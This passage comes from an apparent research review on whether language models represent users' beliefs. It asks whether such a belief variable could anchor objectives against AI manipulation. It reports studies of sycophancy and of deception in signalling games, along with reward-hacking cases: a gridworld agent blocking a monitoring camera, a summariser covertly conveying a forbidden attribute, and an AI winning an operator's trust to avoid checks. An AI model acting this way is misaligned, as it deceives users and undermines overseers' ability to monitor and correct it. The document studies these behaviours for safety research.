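This would be a serious problem for an objective that held the operator's belief at a default value. The designers would find the representation of that belief under one set of prompts, but the AI would work under many others, where the objective might hold fixed something that no longer tracked the belief.

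Larger models may be less fragile. Bortoletto and colleagues found that models' representations of belief improved with size and with training to follow instructions. Larger models can also be much better at the task. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4 answered both versions correctly for 97 percent of the belief stories, and Mistral did so for 31 percent. But van Duijn and colleagues point out that a model may use its representations of beliefs only when a text looks like a false-belief test. An AI planning how to guard a diamond has no such cue, since nobody is asking it what the operator thinks.

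They propose to test this by changing a represented belief while a model plays Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must act on what the others know. If the model's moves changed to suit the new belief, the representation would affect its actions as well as its answers. As of October 2026, they knew of nobody who had tried this.

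## What chat models represent about the person they talk to

Noor and Bob are characters in stories that describe what each of them saw. An AI trained not to manipulate people would mostly be protecting its user, and it has no such description of what the user has seen. It has to infer the user's beliefs from what they write, and those beliefs may change during the conversation.

### A summary of the user in 128 numbers

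In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for what a language model has inferred about its user, in a form that researchers could read and change. Five of the 13 attributes they chose are social, such as gender, income and political orientation. The other eight concern how the user thinks and treats the AI, including their emotional state, their trust in AI, and whether they want the truth or only confirmation of their existing views.

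The method works as follows:

1. The researchers show a model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. The probabilities it gives to the options count as its beliefs about that user.
2. One copy of the model, the teacher, reads the conversation without the questions. A learned matrix *A* compresses its activations *h* at the end of the conversation into 128 numbers, *v* = *Ah*.
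3. Another copy, the student, sees a question about the user but never the conversation. A second learned matrix *B* turns the 128 numbers back into activations, and the researchers add *Bv* to the student's own.
4. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the student's answers match those from step 1. The model itself stays the same throughout.

The student can learn about the user only through the 128 numbers, so those numbers must contain the information needed to answer the questions. Nobody has to label the users, because the standard is what the model itself infers about them.

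Holmov and colleagues applied the method to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. Probes could read the attributes from the summary almost as well as from the original activations, which are 32 times larger.

To change the model's belief about a user's gender, for example, the researchers subtracted the average summary for users it classified as male from the average for users it classified as female, then added the difference to the model's activations through *B*. Such changes flipped 78 percent of Llama's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 percent for changes of the same size computed from the full activations and 13 percent for those in a random direction. The advantage over the full activations was smaller in the other two models, at 23 percentage points for OLMo and 13 for Qwen. Changing the summary also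 affected what the models wrote, such as a story's main character or a film recommendation.

The pushes also flipped 37 percent of Llama's answers about the 12 other attributes. Some of these changes may be sensible, since a higher estimate of somebody's income could justify a different guess about their education. But a path-specific objective has to change one belief and nothing else, so spill-over on this scale would be a serious problem if it reached the AI's estimate of where the diamond is.

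### Planted cues and natural conversations

In many earlier experiments, researchers told the model about the user outright or planted a stereotyped hint. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained on such prompts also work on ordinary conversations. They trained probes on 15,000 everyday requests, each preceded by a cue about the user. The table gives F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 1.

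| Model | Trained on cues, tested on cues | Trained on cues, tested on conversations | Trained on conversations, tested on cues | Trained and tested on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The probes trained on planted cues were nearly perfect on more planted cues but poor on natural conversations. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a planted cue settles the right answer, while in a natural conversation the probe is scored against the model's own guess. The gap is still a reason for caution about the evidence on how models represent other people's beliefs. The prompts about Alice stated her opinion of the film, and the BigToM stories stated whether Noor saw the milk change. A probe that works on such texts might fail on an operator who never says what they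 think.

### Beliefs about the user and the user's beliefs

Nearly all 13 attributes are the model's beliefs about the user. An AI could represent the operator as a calm, middle-income European without representing what the operator thinks has happened to the diamond. The user's trust in AI is the attribute most relevant to the vault example, because an operator who trusts the AI more may check the vault less often.

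The same method could in principle find the operator's belief about the diamond, if step 1 included a question about that belief. Holmov and colleagues have not tried this. It would work only if the model answered about what the operator believes rather than about the diamond itself, and models have had trouble distinguishing the two.

In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), Suzgun, Gur and colleagues studied whether language models can tell belief, knowledge and fact apart. In one test, the user says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. Nature Asia's press release on the published study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), reports that of the 24 models tested, those released from May 2024 onwards were 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and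 tended to correct the user instead. When the belief was attributed to a third person, Mary, the drop was only 1.6 percent.

These models attributed a mistake to Mary much more reliably than to the person they were talking to. They may still have represented the user's belief but responded as if the user had asked whether X is true, a possibility that *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) investigates. Either way, a summary trained on such answers would be least reliable when the user is mistaken, which is when an objective against manipulation needs it most.

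### How a stated opinion changes the answer

Research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users even when the users are wrong, is more directly about the user's beliefs. In a typical experiment, the user states a false opinion and the researchers see how it changes the model's answer.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", before multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Seven models of similar size agreed with the opinion 63.7 percent of the time on average, and the highest rate for any one model was 95.1 percent. Agreement was higher, by 13.6 percent on average, when the opinion was attributed to the user ("I believe") than when it was attributed to somebody else ("they believe").

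Wang and colleagues also estimated which answer Llama-3.1-8B would give if it stopped at each layer. The estimates shifted towards the user's answer at around layers 16 to 19. When they copied last-layer activations from a run without the user's opinion into a run with it, agreement with the user fell by 36 percent. The answer is almost complete by the last layer, so this result is weak evidence of where the opinion began to affect it.

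Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, separated the opinion from the answer. They used questions that a model answers correctly until the user endorses a wrong option, and prepared three versions of each:

- a plain version, which the model answers correctly with "D"
- a version in which the user says the answer is "B", and the model agrees
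- a version with no opinion, in which the labels "B" and "D" have changed places, so that "B" is now correct.

The model answers "B" in both of the last two versions, but only one contains an opinion. The researchers copied activations at the end of the prompt from the plain version into each of the others, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this restored the answer "D". In Llama-3.1-8B, copying had almost no effect on the version with swapped labels before layer 17, where the model retrieves its answer. In the version with an opinion, the effect began around layer 12. The opinion had therefore reached the end of the prompt several layers before the answer did.

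A small set of attention heads in the earlier layers carried the user's opinion. Probes could read the user's answer from these heads much better than the correct answer. Switching off a few of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely affected accuracy on the plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

Chen, Ying and colleagues also ran a control that the experiment with Alice's film opinions lacked. They replaced the name of the user's answer with a description that shared no words with it, so "hydrogen" became "the lightest and most abundant element". Eight of the ten most influential early heads stayed the same, which makes it unlikely that the heads only detect matching words.

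However, the heads do not carry everything the user reveals about their beliefs. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing another answer, only four of the ten heads were the same, and others suppressed the model's original answer. An operator who asks whether the AI is sure about the diamond also reveals doubt, but a procedure that reads only the opinion heads might miss it.

This is the best evidence so far that a chat model represents its user's opinion separately from its own answer. Researchers could remove the opinion without damaging the model's knowledge of the subject, which resembles changing the operator's belief without moving the diamond. But they measured the effect on the model's own answer, whereas a path-specific objective needs the change to affect the model's forecast of what the user will do. Nobody checked whether the model still represented the user's opinion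 without these heads.

*Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how other AIs work, also reports separate attention heads for a model's own beliefs and for the beliefs it attributes to others. Another person's belief can distort the model's judgment of the facts, and the model's own knowledge can override the belief it attributes to that person. Amplifying the relevant heads improved answers by 15.3 percent in a model with 410 million parameters, but by only 3.5 percent in one with 2.8 billion.

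### A record of the opinion, or evidence about the world

A model that changes its answer after hearing the user's opinion may be trying to please the user, or it may be learning from them. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, October 2026) argues that sycophancy about facts is largely learning from the user. On this account, the model treats "the user thinks P" as evidence for P, as it would a line in a textbook, but gives it too much weight.

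Researchers tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on questions the models could answer correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question and varied the claim's source. An unsupported claim from the user swayed the models more than one from a neutral third party, but much less than one from an apparently credible source, such as an expert. The models also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more trustworthy source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly sided with the source.

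In another test, the prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's opinion had about the same effect in both cases, which is hard to explain if the models were mainly seeking the user's approval. But both prompts also said that only factual correctness would be scored, and this may have removed much of the reason to please anyone.

These results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who found that a user's claim to be a beginner or an expert changed agreement by at most 4.4 percent. The newer models may be better at using information about reliability. A stated record of accuracy is also clearer evidence than a user's self-description.

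Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They identified 1,000 weights in each model that supported sycophancy, about one in ten million, and set them to zero. The models gave in to users less often and did about as well as before on unrelated tasks. But they became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was correcting a mistake. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Two searches for sycophancy weights that used different random examples had 70 to 85 percent of their weights in common, so the mechanisms seem to overlap only partly.

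The evidence that models treat opinions partly as evidence is fairly strong, but models could also keep a record of whose opinion it was. A person can remember that a colleague thinks the shop is closed and also become less sure that it is open. The results of Chen, Ying and colleagues suggest that a model may do something similar, storing the opinion first and then using it to choose an answer.

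Even with a separate record, using the opinion as evidence causes a problem for anyone who wants to set it by hand. To take an invented example, suppose that the AI gives the diamond a 90 percent chance of being safe, and that the operator judges such matters correctly 75 percent of the time. If the AI learns that the operator thinks the diamond is gone, its estimate should fall to

0.9 × 0.25 / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.75.

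Now suppose that the designers set the operator's belief to "gone" because that is its default value. They have learned nothing new about the diamond, so the estimate should stay where it was:

P(diamond safe | do(operator thinks it is gone)) = 0.9.

A network that treats the inserted belief as evidence will lower its own estimate about the diamond to 0.75, even though the designers meant to change only the operator's belief in the calculation. The problem is worse if the network doesn't represent the operator's belief separately, because then the designers can only edit the network's estimate about the diamond.

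It is still unclear how far a model's representation of the truth is entangled with its user's opinion. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) provides some evidence that the two can be separated. Steering Gemma-3 in a direction associated with truth made its answers more accurate but didn't stop it from giving in to users. Steering it against sycophancy stopped it from giving in and had little effect on accuracy.

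Other results point towards entanglement. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then kept the probe fixed while the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading rose when the model switched to a correct answer supplied by the user, but also when the user merely asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer. The probe seemed to follow the answer the model was keeping, although this did not hold on new questions in four of the other models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, the truth readings for questions about AI consciousness swung back and forth while the model processed a scripted argument between two sides. Designers who used such a probe to check that an edit had left the diamond alone could easily be misled.

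How models arrange these representations may also differ from one model to another. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, compared cases where a model gives in to the user on matters of fact with cases where it gives in on matters of opinion. A probe trained on the factual cases scored an AUROC of 0.91 on the opinion cases in Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.61 in Llama-3.1-8B. These probes detect whether the model gives in, not what the user believes, but the difference between the two models is a reason not to assume that a belief variable found in one model will have a counterpart in another.

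A user known to be always wrong would help to separate the two possibilities. When this user says "hydrogen", a record of the user's opinion should change to "hydrogen", while the probability the model itself gives to hydrogen should fall, so a single variable could not represent both.

### Comparing predictions with people who changed their minds

All of the evidence above concerns what a model represents or how it answers, not whether the real user believes what the model attributes to them. Holmov and colleagues deliberately use the model's own estimate of the user as their standard, so their method would count a confident but wrong estimate as a success.

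If an AI plans entirely with its own forecasts, and those forecasts depend on a variable for human beliefs, holding that variable constant would remove the AI's reason to manipulate people, even if the variable were inaccurate. But if the AI is trained on rewards from real people, it could still gain from messages that change what they actually believe, so the variable has to track their real beliefs.

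Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, collected the kind of data needed to check this. GPT-5 tried to persuade people of claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", or of the opposite if they already agreed. The participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before the conversation, after each of GPT-5's messages and at the end. About half barely changed their ratings. The rest tended to change theirs a lot early on and then go partly back. Comparing only the ratings from before and after the conversation would not have shown this pattern.

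The researchers then built a simulated person around a Bayes net, with one node for the disputed claim and three or four for related beliefs. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, each argument strengthens or weakens particular beliefs, and a language model writes the reply. They compared this with a language model that played the person without a Bayes net.

| Measure | Bayes net | Plain language model | Real people |
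|---|---|---|---|
| How human the conversation looked to an AI judge (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 |
| Error in predicting a person's beliefs (lower is better) | 0.143 | 0.145 | 0.151 |

The first row shows that the Bayes net produces believable conversations, but the second is more relevant because it tests how well the simulations predict a particular person's beliefs. For this test, 76 people also reported their related beliefs before and after the conversation. The figure for real people is the error from using one participant to predict another who started with similar beliefs. Both simulations had about the same error, but Moore and colleagues consider the result only a pilot.

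A further test showed that the plain language model was clearly too sensitive to repetition. When the persuader gave no arguments and just repeated that the claim was true or false, the simulated person's belief changed more on average than it did in response to GPT-5's arguments. On one claim about internet censorship, repetition moved the belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. An AI that used such a model of its operator to plan would be badly wrong about which messages change the operator's mind. The Bayes net moved less in response to repetition than to arguments.

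Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*. In their study, 391 people in the UK gave their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after reading three Reddit comments. Six language models then predicted each person's final view on the same five-point scale.

When the models knew a person's starting view, five of the six showed no significant bias in either direction. Their individual predictions were still off by 0.64 to 0.82 points on average. People often didn't change their minds at all, so a forecast of no change would be a demanding benchmark. The models also predicted changes that were too frequent and too small, and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing.

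All six models failed without the starting views, and descriptions of each person's demographics and personality didn't consistently help. An accurate set of attributes like those of Holmov and colleagues may therefore be of little use for working out what a particular person thinks. This is a practical reason to distinguish what a model represents about the user from what the user believes.

Both studies compared people with a simulation's outputs, not with a variable inside a model that was talking to them. The wildfire study did compare internal variables with survey answers, but not with changes in people's beliefs over time. A stronger test would combine the approaches by reading a model's representation of the user's belief after every message, then asking the user what they believe. Moore and colleagues point out that repeated questions can affect people's answers, so some participants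 should be asked only at the end. Researchers could also give half the participants the AI's chosen message and the other half a default one, then check whether the difference in the model's readings between the groups matched the difference in reported beliefs.

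## Other objectives against manipulation, and what they also block

A path-specific objective for beliefs would need a variable that tracks what the real user believes, and nobody has yet shown that a chat model contains one. Other proposals against manipulation rely on other facts about the person, such as their decisions, approval or values. These proposals also discourage some influence people would want from an AI, including teaching and honest warnings.

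### Deception in a war game

Deceiving people means giving them false beliefs, so a definition of deception depends on a definition of belief. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane, Ward and Åslund define belief in terms of behaviour, without needing access to anybody's mind. On their definition, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the proposition was false.

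Their main example is a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong 90 percent of the time, and only the signaller knows whether it is strong. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

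Suppose the target attacks whenever the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then gets 0 + 1 = 1 point for retreating and 2 + 0 = 2 points for defending, so it does best to defend every time. The target still does best to leave a defender alone, because nine in ten defenders are strong.

When a weak signaller defends, the target believes that it is strong. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

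- the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision
- the target falsely believes the proposition
- the signaller does not believe it.

Intention can also be tested through behaviour. A weak signaller would retreat if the target were certain not to attack, because retreating would then earn 3 points and defending only 2. It therefore defended in order to prevent the attack.

The signaller observes its own strength directly, but it defends whether it is strong or weak, so this definition, read literally, implies that it has no belief about its strength. Similarly, a vault operator who would do and say the same things whatever had happened to the diamond would have no belief about the diamond, and the AI could not deceive them about it. This matters little for removing incentives, since a belief that affects nothing the operator does cannot affect the AI's reward through the operator.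 But the operator might still reasonably object to being misled.

### Cutting the path, or checking each policy

To apply a path-specific objective, the researchers removed the arrow leading from the signaller's decision to the target's during training. The signaller then learned as though nothing it did could affect whether the target attacked. It could still control only the point it got for choosing the action that suited its strength, so it learned to retreat when weak.

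This version of the objective fixes the target's decision and has no separate variable for the target's belief. Decisions are much easier to observe than beliefs, but fixing the decision is a blunter method because it removes the incentive to affect what the target does by any means. The researchers acknowledge that an agent trained this way will also not try to persuade, teach or coordinate with people.

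Their second game shows the drawback. The signaller sees 0, 1 or 2, each with equal probability, and sends a number to the target, who bets on what the signaller saw. The signaller earns a reward when the target bets correctly. In one round out of ten, it can earn more if the target bets on the next number up (with 0 following 2). A deceptive signaller lies only in those rounds. The target still does best by following the signal, which is right 90 percent of the time, whereas guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

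With the arrow removed, the signaller's reward no longer depends on what it sends, so it has no reason to send the right number. The signaller learns nothing, and the target gets no useful information.

The researchers tested an alternative called shielding. The procedure starts with a policy known to be safe and looks for policies that earn more. Before accepting a new policy, it checks every situation that can arise in the game, and it keeps the safe policy if the new one would be deceptive in any of them.

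| Training | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
| Path-specific objective | Honest, highest reward possible without deception | Not deceptive, but learns nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, highest reward possible without deception | Honest, highest reward possible without deception |

The researchers report no reward figures, but the war game's payoffs can be used to calculate how much reward honesty loses. An honest signaller averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, only 0.1 less than the 2.9 a deceptive one averages.

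Shielding is clearly better in the number game, but it needs more information, because checking whether the target's belief is false requires access to the truth. That is easy to get when a computer has drawn the number. In the vault, the truth is whether the diamond is still there, which is what ELK is supposed to find out. Shielding also checks only propositions chosen in advance, and it permits manipulation that creates no false beliefs, such as frightening somebody with true stories. The researchers describe the work as a proof of concept. Both games last one step, the target's policy never changes, and checking every situation may be impossible in a realistic problem.

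### Approval for one step at a time

Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the paper on path-specific objectives, later worked on a method that does not involve locating anybody's belief. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, introduced "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by the reward it earns now plus all the rewards that follow. MONA scores it by

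*r*ᴵ + *r*ᴬ,

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

Suppose an AI can spend Monday winning the vault operator's trust in the camera. This earns nothing on Monday but raises Tuesday's reward from 3 to 8, because the operator no longer sends anyone to check the vault. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's action with the extra 5 points. Under MONA, that action gets only Monday's reward of zero plus whatever approval the overseer gives it.

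The paper's incentive theorem applies the graphical test for control incentives. When a MONA agent chooses an action, it has a control incentive over the state that results immediately, the immediate reward and the approval for that action, but none over later states or later rewards. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning has an incentive over all of them. The proof is that later rewards don't count towards the score of the present action, so no path through a later state ends at anything the MONA agent is trying to increase.

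The operator's beliefs on Tuesday are part of a later state, so the theorem covers them without anyone having to find them in a network, work out their default value or check for second copies. This is a considerable advantage over a path-specific objective for beliefs.

The simplest of the paper's experiments takes place on a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. For MONA, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that pushes in exactly one box.

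Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA from data the original researchers released, then replaced the computed approval with approval from a classifier trained on examples.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
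| MONA, approval computed from the intended policy | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

In the last row, the agent mostly failed to do anything useful. Heath attributes this to too little training, since that run had 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original runs. The second row is a favourable case, because the approval came from a policy that already solved the task as intended. But MONA can also work after an agent has discovered the trick, since an agent that always blocked the camera unlearned the behaviour when Farquhar and colleagues trained it with MONA.

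### Manipulating the person who approves

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to increase the approval itself. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it could do this by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. They also say that MONA cannot prevent sycophancy when the agent earns its reward by agreeing with the user in a single reply. MONA removes the incentive to build trust for later use, but not the incentive to tell a convincing lie for immediate approval. Letting the agent explain its actions before the overseer judges them makes this kind of manipulation more likely.

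Another of the paper's experiments suggests that trying to prevent this by basing approval on what happens after the action would bring back the original problem. A language model summarised loan applications and then decided, from its summary alone, whether to accept them. The researchers constructed the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, and they penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. In one version, they based the approval for a summary on the decision that a separate, unchanging model made after reading it. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the separate model decided accordingly.

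In this experiment, an agent with an interest in the reader's decision steered it without stating the forbidden fact. The reader was a language model, but people could be open to the same influence. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. This protects people's later beliefs by making the overseer's present belief about the plan matter more to the agent. The human simulator in ELK depends on its evaluator in a similar way.

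MONA permits more legitimate influence than a path-specific objective does. An AI tutor trained with MONA can learn to give a dull exercise today if the overseer expects the student to benefit next month, but not an exercise whose benefits no overseer would predict. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limit with "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They prove that MONA would lose no performance if the overseer's approval were a perfect forecast under the best possible policy, so how much performance it loses depends on how far ahead the overseer can predict.

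### Values with and without the AI

Max Harms works on corrigibility, the property of an AI that helps people to correct and control it. In 2024 Harms proposed discouraging manipulation by comparing a person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. The proposal scores a policy π by

power given to the person × sim(P(*V* | π), P(*V* | π₀)),

where *V* stands for the person's values and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. The function sim is 1 when the two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap.

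For example, suppose that a user has a 20 percent chance of coming to care a great deal about pigs if the AI does nothing, and an 80 percent chance if it tells them moving stories about pigs. One measure that Harms suggests is e^(−*D*), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here

*D* = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.8) ≈ 0.83,

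so sim is about 0.44, and telling the stories costs the AI more than half its score.

A path-specific objective would make the AI indifferent to this change, while Harms's formula penalises the AI for it. Under the formula, the AI would therefore avoid altering people's values even as a side effect, but it would also have a reason to keep people as they would have been without the AI. Harms admitted that this would discourage an AI from discussing even the history of philosophy, and offered the comparison only as a stopgap until somebody found a better measure. A reader pointed out that the formula also penalises the AI for protecting a person whom somebody else would have manipulated if the AI had done nothing. Harms agreed that the version was inadequate and suggested limiting the comparison to a single moment of inaction.

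Steven Byrnes's post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* is about whether anyone can define the difference between counsel and manipulation. In it, Byrnes considered the stopgap worse than Harms admitted, because even plain, true information can change what a person wants.

Harms replied in the comments on the post that the proposal concerns terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI may tell someone that a shop is closed, even though this changes their plan to go there. It should not change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs' suffering. Harms also described driving home, learning that an accident had closed the road, and taking a detour. The news changed Harms's plan but not how Harms judged outcomes.

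Byrnes then added a note to the post saying that the original objection might be an overstatement. The distinction seems to answer the objection for shops and roads. But Harms agreed that an AI might also warp somebody's values by telling them a series of facts, and the distinction gives no reason to let the AI tell them those facts. Byrnes still saw no way to build such an abstract distinction into the kind of AI the post is about, which would have motivations loosely modelled on human ones.

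The variable in Harms's proposal is the person's values, so a representation of their beliefs would not supply it. Comparing values also does not catch ordinary deception, because an AI that falsely told the operator that the diamond was safe would leave the operator's values unchanged. The other factor in the formula, the person's power, would have to penalise the lie. Harms later withdrew the formula after finding that its measure of power could reward an AI for making the world terrible by most people's standards.

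### Explaining something without caring whether anyone understands

Another approach is to build an AI that provides relevant information but doesn't try to influence what people end up wanting. Byrnes finds this attractive and close to what people ordinarily mean by not manipulating somebody, but rejects it. In Byrnes's view, the most important use of advanced AI is to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. To explain a hard idea well, an AI has to aim for its listeners to understand, so that it notices where they are confused and tries another explanation. Nominally, it would be trying to change their beliefs and not their desires, but Byrnes considers the two entangled.

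Byrnes does not discuss path-specific objectives, but the objection applies to them if the delicate state is a belief. For example, suppose it is four in the afternoon and a user of an AI adviser plans to take the six o'clock ferry home, but the last ferry leaves at five. The adviser earns 10 points if the user gets home tonight and 12 if the user books a room at a partner hotel, and it loses 1 point for interrupting. It can say nothing, say truthfully that the last ferry is at five, or say falsely that all the ferries have been cancelled. If it says they have been cancelled, the user will book the room.

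| What the scoring holds fixed | Say nothing | True warning | False cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| The user's beliefs, as they would be after silence | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The user's beliefs, as they would be after a true warning | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Only the user's preferences | 0 | 9 | 11 |

Without protection against manipulation, the adviser lies. A path-specific objective with silence as the default removes the reward for lying, but also the reward for the warning. The score is calculated as if the user will still arrive at six whatever the adviser says, so a warning counts only as an interruption.

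Choosing a true warning as the default doesn't help. The score now assumes that the user knows about the five o'clock ferry even if the adviser never mentions it, so the adviser saves itself the interruption and says nothing. More generally, suppose that the reward is the sum of a part *g*(*a*) that depends directly on the message and a part *h*(*B*) that depends on the user's belief. The difference between the scores of two messages *a* and *a*′ is then

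[*g*(*a*) + *h*(*B*_ā)] − [*g*(*a*′) + *h*(*B*_ā)] = *g*(*a*) − *g*(*a*′),

and the default *ā* has dropped out. If a correction helps only by changing what the user believes, it earns nothing under any default.

When the two parts interact, the default can change the outcome, but not necessarily for the better. For example, an adviser trained with the true warning as its default might reserve a seat on the five o'clock ferry but let the user arrive at six.

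Holding only preferences fixed, as Harms's distinction suggests, makes the warning worthwhile again, because the ferry times affect the user's plan but not the wish to get home. But it also makes the lie worthwhile again, and the lie scores higher. Designers could add the shield from the war game, which would reject the lie and leave the warning as the best option, but they would then need to know whether the ferries were running. They could check a published timetable, but Byrnes is concerned with cases where the AI has discovered something people don't yet know.

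A more direct remedy is to reward true statements. If each one earns 2 points, the warning scores 2 − 1 = 1 under the path-specific objective with silence as the default, so the adviser gives it. But the adviser could score the same by saying that the timetable's third footnote applies on weekdays outside the summer season. Byrnes's objection still holds in a narrower form, because the adviser has a reason to say something true but no reason to make itself clear or check that the user has understood.

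A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests that an AI could try to make people fully understand the evidence and arguments without trying to affect their conclusion. The ferry adviser could earn points if the user can say what the footnote means, with the user's decision about whether to leave early held fixed in the scoring. This would reward clear explanations, but designers would have to measure what the user has understood and separate understanding the evidence from accepting the conclusion, which are almost the same with a ferry timetable. The adviser could still choose which evidence to explain, so designers would also need a standard for a fair selection.

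Byrnes also considers using the conclusions that a person would reach after unlimited reflection in good conditions. These would fail as a default value in a path-specific objective, for the same reason as the true warning. They could work as a target, where the AI's reward rises as the person's actual belief gets closer to them. The adviser would then have an incentive to help the user understand, but it would again have a control incentive over the user's belief, and the method would depend on the target being right. Byrnes doubts that such reflection always has a well-defined result, and has no idea how to train an AI to aim for it.

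Under MONA, an overseer who knew the timetable would approve of the warning because it would get the user home. If the user were also the overseer, the adviser could earn approval for the lie by making it convincing.

Byrnes's objection is much less damaging for an AI that can earn its reward without changing anyone's mind. The vault AI can lock doors and sound alarms while its scoring holds the operator's beliefs fixed. Designers could leave warnings about a glass replica to a separate reporter, provided the reporter was a direct translator.

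## Whether the cases describe one variable

None of the papers on eliciting latent knowledge, belief probes or path-specific objectives compares all the candidates for a human-belief variable, so the table and the arguments after it are inferences that combine separately reported results. The table's columns are the five requirements that follow from applying the path-specific formula to a belief. "Persona readings" are the probes for Bob's sums and for the beliefs of Darwin's era.

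| Candidate | Actual person's belief | Separate from the facts | Default value available | Forecast responds to it | Nothing left outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vault simulator | Belief if shown | Yes | Yes, from default evidence | Only if the predictor uses it | Unknown |
| Evaluation simulator | Yes, by definition | Yes, in the graph | Yes, in the graph | Yes, in the graph | Assumed |
| Alice probe | Perhaps only matching words | Readable separately | No | Untested | Unknown |
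| Persona readings | A fixed view | Readable separately | Same as actual | Untested | Unknown |
| Story-character beliefs | Yes, in the story | Partly | Yes, by editing the story | Answers change | No single place |
| User model | Mostly traits | No, edits spill over | Untested | Replies change | Chosen attributes only |

The evaluation simulator best matches the human-belief variable that objectives against manipulation need, but it is a node that researchers drew in a graph. Among the things researchers have found inside networks, representations of story characters' beliefs are the closest match.

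### One function, three beliefs

There is a good argument for grouping the human simulator with the belief variable. In a causal model, each variable that isn't a decision has a structural function, which computes the variable's value from the nodes pointing to it and some chance factors. For the operator's belief, the inputs are whatever the operator sees and hears. A human simulator is the same kind of function, since it takes evidence and returns what a human would believe. Friedl and colleagues make this explicit in their version, where they define the evaluator's verdict as the most probable answer given the nodes that point to it.

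Call this function *f*, and let *o*ₐ be everything the operator sees and hears if the AI takes action *a*. Then

- belief if shown = *f*(predicted footage, list of actions)
- actual belief = *f*(*o*ₐ)
- default belief = *f*(*o*_ā).

A path-specific objective uses the last of these values in the score. If the human simulator describes the operator accurately, designers could therefore get the default belief from it, even though ELK researchers are trying to avoid such a simulator.

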